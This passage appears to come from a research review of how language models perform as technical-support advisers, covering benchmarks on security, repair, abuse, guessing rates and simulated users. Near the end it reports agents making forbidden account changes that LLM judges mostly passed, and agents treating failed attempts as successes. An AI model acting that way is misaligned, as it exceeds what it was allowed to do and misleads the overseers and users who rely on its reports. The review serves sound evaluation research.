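
*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 450 questions based on Reddit posts. Researchers with more than ten years' experience in the field wrote a marking scheme for each question, and a language model used these schemes to score 40,500 answers from 18 models. The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. Even for GPT 5.0, the best model, about 7% of answers scored below 65%. Newer versions of most models scored about the same as older ones, so AI may be improving more slowly at this kind of advice than at incident investigation.

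The scheme awards points for avoiding false statements as well as for supplying necessary facts, so the 82% is not the share of those facts that the models supplied. On a question about Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, 8 of the 21 points for factual content are for avoiding false statements, so an answer with no relevant content would still earn 38% of the 21.

### Whether the same question gets the same answer

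The last column of the Carnegie Mellon table shows consistency. The researchers first extracted the sentences in each answer that addressed the checklist. Each prompt had ten answers, which form 45 pairs. For each pair, another language model estimated whether the statements in one answer followed logically from those in the other (called entailment), and did this in both directions. Kim and colleagues counted a prompt as consistent if its average entailment score was above 0.5.

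That threshold is low. Suppose seven of the ten answers say an app is safe and three say it isn't. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 24 match (21 among the seven and 3 among the three). If matching pairs score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.53 and the prompt counts as consistent, even though three in ten users would get the opposite advice from the rest.

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but had the lowest quality scores. A person who gets the same answer after asking a chatbot a question twice therefore has little reason to think it is correct.

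Good answers can also contradict each other. One user wrote that a site was surely safe because it had HTTPS. Claude 4.7 answered in two runs and scored at least 9 each time. One answer said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and proof that the site controls its domain name, while the other said that it guarantees only encryption.

The first answer is more accurate, and someone who read both might be unsure what the padlock proves. But both answers said that HTTPS doesn't make a site safe and that most phishing sites use it, so either would have protected the user from the main danger. According to an appendix to the paper, the example came from outside the formal test, so it doesn't show how common such contradictions are.

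A missing detail can matter more than this contradiction. Gemini 3.1 gave two highly rated answers about Linux file permissions, but only one recommended stricter settings for private files. A user who received the other could leave those files readable by other people with accounts on the machine, and would have no reason to ask again.

### Repairing phones, computers and disks

Bad repair advice can destroy a device or the data on it. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 questions from Reddit about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Experienced technicians wrote a reference solution for each. The researchers also translated the questions into Bangla and tested six models on both versions.

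A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and as either safe (1) or unsafe (0) for someone without expertise. The overall score is:

(correctness ÷ 5 + completeness ÷ 5 + practicality ÷ 5 + safety) ÷ 4.

GPT-5.4 did best, with an overall score of 0.84 for data recovery in English. But its average for correctness there was only about 3.4 out of 5, where 3 means the answer misses important technical points. Its marks for completeness and safety raised the total. Under the scoring formula, an unsafe answer can still score 0.75 if it is otherwise perfect.

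Phone repair was the hardest subject. The averages below are weighted by the number of questions in each of the paper's categories.

| Model, on phone repair | Correctness, English (of 5) | Safe answers, English | Safe answers, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 75% | 47% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.0 | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 4 | 2.3 | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.9 | 22% | 22% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.7 | 18% | 14% |
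| Gemini 3.1 | 2.6 | 13% | 13% |

Claude's unsafe answers often lacked adequate warnings about batteries, liquid damage or opening the device. Llama 4 was the least correct model but was rated much safer than Claude, perhaps because vague answers contain fewer dangerous steps. Across all 11,892 answers in the study, correctness and safety were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

The very low safety figures may partly result from the test's instructions, which told the models to act as experts and answer in "one concise paragraph", leaving little room for warnings. Some repairs, such as replacing a glued-in battery, are also hard for a beginner to do safely, however good the answer is. No technician checked the safety ratings. The judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.4, so the self-preference that Kim and colleagues found may have inflated GPT-5.4's lead.

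Most models also gave less accurate answers in Bangla. In computer repair, the average correctness score fell from 3.0 to 2.6. The judge also had to read Bangla, so its mistakes may explain some of the gap. Still, GPT-5.4's safety rating for phone repair fell from 75% to 47%, a drop large enough to be worrying. People who ask in Bangla may have the least access to a professional repairer.

### The right steps in the wrong order

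Even GPT-5.4 sometimes suggested running a disk repair tool before copying the disk. A repair tool can be useful, but it may write to the disk and overwrite the files the user wants to recover. If the disk is physically failing, running the tool may also make it fail completely before it has been copied. It is safer to stop using the disk, copy all of it to another one, and try repairs only on the copy. A badly damaged disk should go to a specialist before any of these steps.

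A grader could easily miss this mistake. If a checklist covers only whether the answer mentions copying the disk and whether it suggests a repair tool, an answer would get full marks with the two steps in either order. The checklist needs a separate item for the order.

Backing up first is right when a disk is failing but may be wrong when a computer is infected. In the 2024 study, Prakash and colleagues marked all three models down for telling users to make a backup before removing malicious software, because the backup could contain infected files. Copying personal photographs first is still reasonable, but copying every program as well may bring the infection back.

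### When standard advice can endanger the person asking

The order of steps matters even more when the attacker lives in the same house. Some people use phones, shared accounts or hidden trackers to watch and control a partner, which researchers call technology-facilitated abuse. If the person being abused follows standard security advice to remove the tracking software and change the passwords, the abusive partner will notice the loss of access and may respond with violence or destroy evidence. The person being abused may first need a safety plan and a record of the abuse.

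In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on questions from research interviews, Reddit and Quora. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are general models, while Ruth and Aimee were designed for victims of partner violence. The researchers prompted the general models to put the victim's safety first.

Experts found faults in 86% of 268 answers from four chatbots. They rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's as unsafe, with the other two chatbots in between. The specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones, although the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, one of the specialised chatbots.

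"Unsafe" usually meant that a warning was missing. In 80 cases, the answer didn't warn that changing settings or accounts could provoke the abuser. The omission may not harm someone who already fears this. Other advice was ineffective. The chatbots recommended a virtual private network (VPN) 21 times against spyware, account hijacking or harassment. A VPN hides internet traffic from others on the network, but it can't stop spyware on the phone from reading messages.

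The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate the chatbots' answers. These participants felt most confident about following Aimee's advice, which the experts had rated unsafe most often. They rated the answers that the experts considered flawless no higher than the rest, but there were only 22 of those, so this is weak evidence that people can't recognise good advice. Many participants saw the danger, and they mentioned the fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments.

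All four chatbots are now old, and newer models may give more warnings. However, the models in the repair test were more recent and still left out warnings about batteries.

### Why the results differ so much

Claude 4.7 gave good answers to 91% of the Carnegie Mellon prompts, while 18% of Claude 4.6's answers about phone repair were rated safe. The two versions are closely related, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

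Many of the Carnegie Mellon prompts require only a correct explanation, such as how to recognise a fake web address. The repair questions often require a diagnosis from an incomplete description, followed by work on a fragile device. Claude could also search the web and write at any length in the Carnegie Mellon test, but had to fit its repair advice into one paragraph.

The graders differ too. Human experts checked the answers about abuse against official sources, while a language model judged the safety of the repair advice without seeing the technicians' solutions. Language models acting as judges can disagree about which system is best, as they did in the test of supercomputer support at Purdue University.

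How an evaluation treats risk probably matters most. Suppose a woman asks how to remove spyware from her phone, and the answer correctly explains how to reset it. This answer could score high on a general security checklist. The experts on abuse would rate it unsafe if it was clear that her partner had installed the spyware and the answer didn't warn her about how he might react. Rating safety separately prevents a clear explanation from making up for that omission, as it can in an average score.

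The high scores are therefore a good reason to ask a leading chatbot how phishing works or what a security setting does, but they are weak evidence that its advice is reliable for steps the user can't undo, such as opening a phone, repairing a failing disk or cutting off an abusive partner's access.

### How often models guess

A chatbot that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from many fields. Its guessing rate, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is:

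wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly.

The firm's main index is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply the following approximate results for three leading models in late 2026:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
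| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. An expert who can spot mistakes might prefer Fable, but someone who would act on whatever the chatbot wrote might be safer with Carbon, even though it would decline to answer more than a third of the time. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among the leading models, at 4%.

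Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 13 correct answers for every wrong one.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the firm's list, 1%. The rates come from unusually hard questions about many subjects, so they don't show how often a chatbot guesses when somebody asks why a laptop won't start. They also don't measure whether a factually correct answer leaves out a safety warning, such as that a punctured battery can catch fire.

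## Support in which the user has to carry out the steps

VIGIL, Amazon's helpdesk software, can run a repair on an employee's computer. A chatbot that advises someone at home usually can't, so the person has to describe the problem, carry out the advice and decide whether it worked. No published trial seems to have followed people through all three steps to see whether they solved their problem safely. The evidence covers the steps separately, and much of it comes from simulated users or from medicine.

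### One case in seven steps

Suppose a retired teacher hears from friends that her email account is sending them messages she didn't write. She asks a chatbot for help. A good conversation would go roughly as follows:

1. Describe: she explains what has happened.
2. Clarify: the chatbot asks which email service she uses, whether she can still sign in, and whether the messages appear in her "sent" folder.
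3. Diagnose: either somebody has broken into the account, or somebody is forging her address without having access to it. Unfamiliar sign-ins suggest a break-in. An empty "sent" folder proves little, because an intruder can delete messages.
4. Advise: after a break-in, she should use a device she trusts to change the password, sign out all other devices, remove unfamiliar recovery addresses and forwarding rules, and turn on a second login step.
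5. Act: she finds these settings and changes them.
6. Check: she makes sure that nobody else still has access.
7. Escalate: if she can't sign in or the messages continue, she contacts the email provider or someone else who can help.

A user who makes a mistake partway through may see no sign of it at the end. If someone whose email account has been broken into changes the password but overlooks a rule that forwards her mail to the intruder, the strange messages may stop while the intruder keeps receiving her mail, including password-reset links for other accounts.

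### Describing the problem

Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 or over. Only nine requests included a screenshot. The most common fault, in 24 requests, was missing context, such as the device type or app name. Other requests included so much detail that the problem was hard to find. Some people used their own terms, such as "power going off" for a locked phone.

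The researchers then had GPT-4o, in the version available in early 2025, work on 48 of the requests. The model wrote up to three follow-up questions, used the answers to rewrite the request as a short search query, and proposed one solution. Experts graded the results:

| Method | Correct solution | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search with the original request | 35.4% | 2.1% | 62.5% |
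| Google search with the rewritten request | 68.8% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o's own solution to the rewritten request | 68.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

Rewriting the requests nearly doubled the share of correct solutions, but better wording may explain only part of the gain. The rewritten requests also contained facts that the originals lacked, taken from records of earlier conversations in which a human helper had already obtained them. A chatbot would have to get those facts from the user.

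Experts rated a quarter of the rewrites only partly correct, because these rewrites omitted something essential or added an invented detail. If a rewrite of the teacher's request left out that she can no longer sign in, the chatbot would direct her to settings she can't reach.

People who help older relatives may also benefit. In a test, 48 younger adults said they understood 93.7% of the rewritten requests and 65.8% of the originals. This probably overstates the improvement, since they always read the original first and saw only rewrites that experts had judged correct.

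### Asking before advising

Sharifi and colleagues also showed the follow-up questions to 34 other older adults. In 79.8% of responses, participants said they could answer the question, and in another 10.0% they said "maybe". That is encouraging, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to ask questions, and an ordinary chatbot may give advice without asking any first.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, looked for this behavior in medical conversations. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and tried each on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, this happened in none of the 12 conversations.

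In one case, the patient wrote about vomiting and suggested food poisoning, and only later was it revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which was the decisive fact. No model's first reply asked about long-term illness or medicines without the instruction, and only one of the three did with it, so models that asked more questions didn't reliably ask the right one. The models were more careful when the opening message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming.

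Four cases are too few to give a rate, but email problems could well follow the same pattern. The same intruder could lead a user to report "I've been hacked," which is alarming, or "my email is acting up," which sounds like a minor fault. The most important question might be whether somebody she lives with knows her password, because locking out an abusive partner can be dangerous.

### A medical trial with the public

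The clearest evidence that a capable model can fail to help an untrained person also comes from medicine. In 2026, Bean and colleagues published a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that people with a model did no better than a control group without AI.

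The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and current models may well do better with the public. But a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the gap of about 60 points, since the models had that knowledge when they worked alone from a complete description. A person may leave out an important symptom, or may not recognise the right answer among several the model suggests.

Both could happen with the email account. The teacher may not mention that she typed her password into a fake delivery website last week, because she sees no connection. If the chatbot lists a forged address, a stolen password and malicious software as possible causes, she still has to work out which one applies.

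The trial weakens the case for relying on tests with complete, well-written questions, however well models score on them, but it doesn't show how often people would fail with an email problem.

### Saying one could follow the advice

In the older-adults study, the 34 participants also rated solutions that GPT-4o had written. In 81.6% of responses, they said they could follow the solution, and in another 13.1% they said "maybe". The paper's summary reports the combined 94.7% as finding the solutions "highly actionable".

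Nobody carried out the steps, and participants rated only solutions that experts had already judged correct. If the 81.6% applied equally to every correct solution, about 56% of requests (0.688 × 0.816) would get a correct solution that the person felt able to follow, and some of those people would still fail when they tried.

Participants with more existing skill were more confident that they could follow a solution. The rank correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. So those who most need the help may feel least able to use it. The study can't show whether the confident participants could follow the solutions. It also included no real beginners, and the typical participant scored 62 out of 70 on a self-reported measure of skill with mobile devices.

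The teacher can easily read "remove any unfamiliar forwarding address", but the setting may be missing from the phone app, and she may not remember whether she set up one of the addresses herself. The order of the steps also matters, as it did for the failing disks in the study by Rahman and colleagues. If she changes the password but leaves the intruder's recovery address in place, the intruder can reset the password and lock her out.

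### Guiding a simulated user

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which the support agent can't do everything itself. A language model plays a customer with a faulty mobile phone. The agent can change the customer's account, for example by allowing roaming abroad, but only the customer can operate the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. Software then checks whether the phone works. The test has 114 such telecoms tasks, covering lost service, mobile data and picture messages.

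GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of the tasks and o4-mini in 42%. When the agents could operate the phone themselves, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Having to guide a user explains much of that difference, but perhaps not all, because the agents that worked alone also received a clear written summary of the problem.

Success fell to nearly zero when a task needed more than seven actions. Securing the email account takes at least five actions, and more if the teacher has several rules to remove or has reused the password elsewhere.

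These limits have since disappeared, at least on this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists two models at 99.1% and a third at 98.8%. The leaders include JT-35B-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which are not among the strongest models overall, so the test probably no longer separates good models from very good ones. The tasks are also public, so newer models may have trained on them.

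Language models do worse at spoken support than at support in text, but the gap is narrowing. *τ-voice*, from Sierra, which led the work on τ²-bench, reports that the best score on spoken versions of its support tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% in text.

The near-perfect telecoms scores are good evidence that models can plan a repair and give instructions in a workable order. They are weaker evidence that the retired teacher could follow those instructions, because the simulated customer operates the phone through ready-made commands. It never has to find the airplane-mode switch, and every command returns a readable result. Some of the simulated customers play a nervous 64-year-old with little technical knowledge, but Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

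### Replacing the simulated user with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, an earlier test involving airline bookings and shop orders. GPT-5.2, acting as the agent, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

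The simulated customers were too helpful. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, and simulators tended to supply names and order numbers that a person would give only when asked. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar study with participants in four countries, found that simulators were a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other participants. It also found that simulators overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

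Nobody in these studies had to repair anything, and the customer only talked. The people playing customers had written instructions, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The 14-point gap also does not carry over to the telecoms test. It could be larger there, because a person can misread an instruction or press the wrong button, or smaller, because someone holding the broken phone can see things that a simulator's script leaves out.

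In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted laboratory tasks themselves, using either a language model or the internet. For one task, those with a model submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Participants' belief that the models had helped them also declined over the course of the study.

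### Knowing whether it worked

The teacher will probably judge success by whether her friends stop complaining. Zhou and colleagues compared people's judgements with an automatic check of the final database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Either side could be wrong. The benchmark's checks contain known errors. A customer may be dissatisfied with a correct refusal, and one who sees only the conversation may miss a wrong change in the database, much as the teacher may miss a forwarding rule.

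Asking another language model to review the conversation may not help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 11 cases from airline and shop tasks in which an agent had made a forbidden change. An LLM judge that read the transcripts passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule that compared the changes made with the changes expected caught all 11. The rule needs a record of the changes, which a chatbot that only gives advice does not have for the teacher's account.

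Agents can also mistake failures for successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, some of them from IT support. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of the tasks, which implies an average success rate of about 36% on the others. A friend's success with a chatbot is therefore limited evidence that the same request will work for the teacher.

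A chatbot could ask the user for a screenshot of each settings page. Screenshots helped analysts at the university security centre check the software's work, but the older adults rarely sent them.

### Handing the case to a person

If the teacher can't regain access, she needs a summary to give to the email provider. It should include when the messages began, what she has changed and whether she can still sign in. None of the 12 medical conversations without special instructions contained a structured summary for a clinician, while 10 of the 12 with special instructions did. Hua and colleagues recorded only whether a summary was present, so some of the summaries may have omitted something important.

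When an intruder has got into a user's account, the provider may send a recovery code to an address the intruder has added, and the intruder may read or delete a support worker's reply. The chatbot should therefore tell the user to use a different address or a phone. It should also take the provider's contact details from a reliable list, since AI search tools have sent people to fake call centres.

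### How her position differs from an analyst's

| | Security analyst | Teacher with a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Searchable logs of sign-ins and devices | Perhaps a short list of recent sign-ins |
| Second opinion | A more expert colleague | A relative, or nobody |
| Checking an answer | Can open the records behind a claim | Can see mainly whether the symptoms stop |
| Control of the account | Usually works from a separate account | May share control with the intruder |

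The teacher does have one advantage over an analyst. If the log shows a sign-in from Sydney, she knows whether she was there, while the analyst may need to phone her to find out. A good chatbot would use this knowledge by asking her about places and dates instead of whether the log "looks suspicious".

In *GuardSec*, Bansimba and Babindamana (2026) argue that existing security tools serve analysts and technically skilled users. They point out that VirusTotal, which the university's analysts used, leaves users to interpret the combined verdicts of some 70 scanners. Their free website, designed for people in Africa, gives a verdict on a suspicious link, phone number or business, and an assistant explains the verdict in plain language.

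GuardSec had an F1 score of 0.89 on 312 items that people had submitted. It treats a missed scam as three times as bad as a false alarm, so in principle it should warn the user whenever the probability of a scam is at least 25% (1 ÷ (1 + 3)). The score measures whether the verdicts were right, but not whether they helped anyone avoid a scam or what happened to people who had already given away a password.

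### Measurements that are missing

Health research has a similar gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information, and most assessed the chatbots' answers or what users reported. Few observed what people did. For technical support, a useful trial would measure:

- the share of all participants whose problem is gone a week later, including those who gave up
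- the share who suffered new harm, such as losing access, deleting files or giving a password to a scammer
- the share of necessary steps that people completed correctly and in a safe order
- the false-reassurance rate: people who wrongly believe the problem is solved ÷ all who believe it is solved
- how often the chatbot asked for the decisive fact before it gave advice
- the share of cases needing expert help in which the person reached a genuine expert.

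Researchers would need to report each of these by participants' prior skill, because an average could hide poor results for beginners.

Researchers could test this kind of support without waiting for real break-ins. They could give volunteers a practice email account with a hidden forwarding rule and an unfamiliar recovery address, and inspect the settings afterwards. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers a suitable design, in which patients were randomly assigned to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or not use it. In a support trial, the group without the chatbot could use web search or ask a relative, as people do now.

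Such a trial is feasible. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or just over 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of problems solved. That is fewer people than took part in the medical trial. Detecting rare harms would require larger groups, for example about 1,140 people in each to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who lose access to their account.
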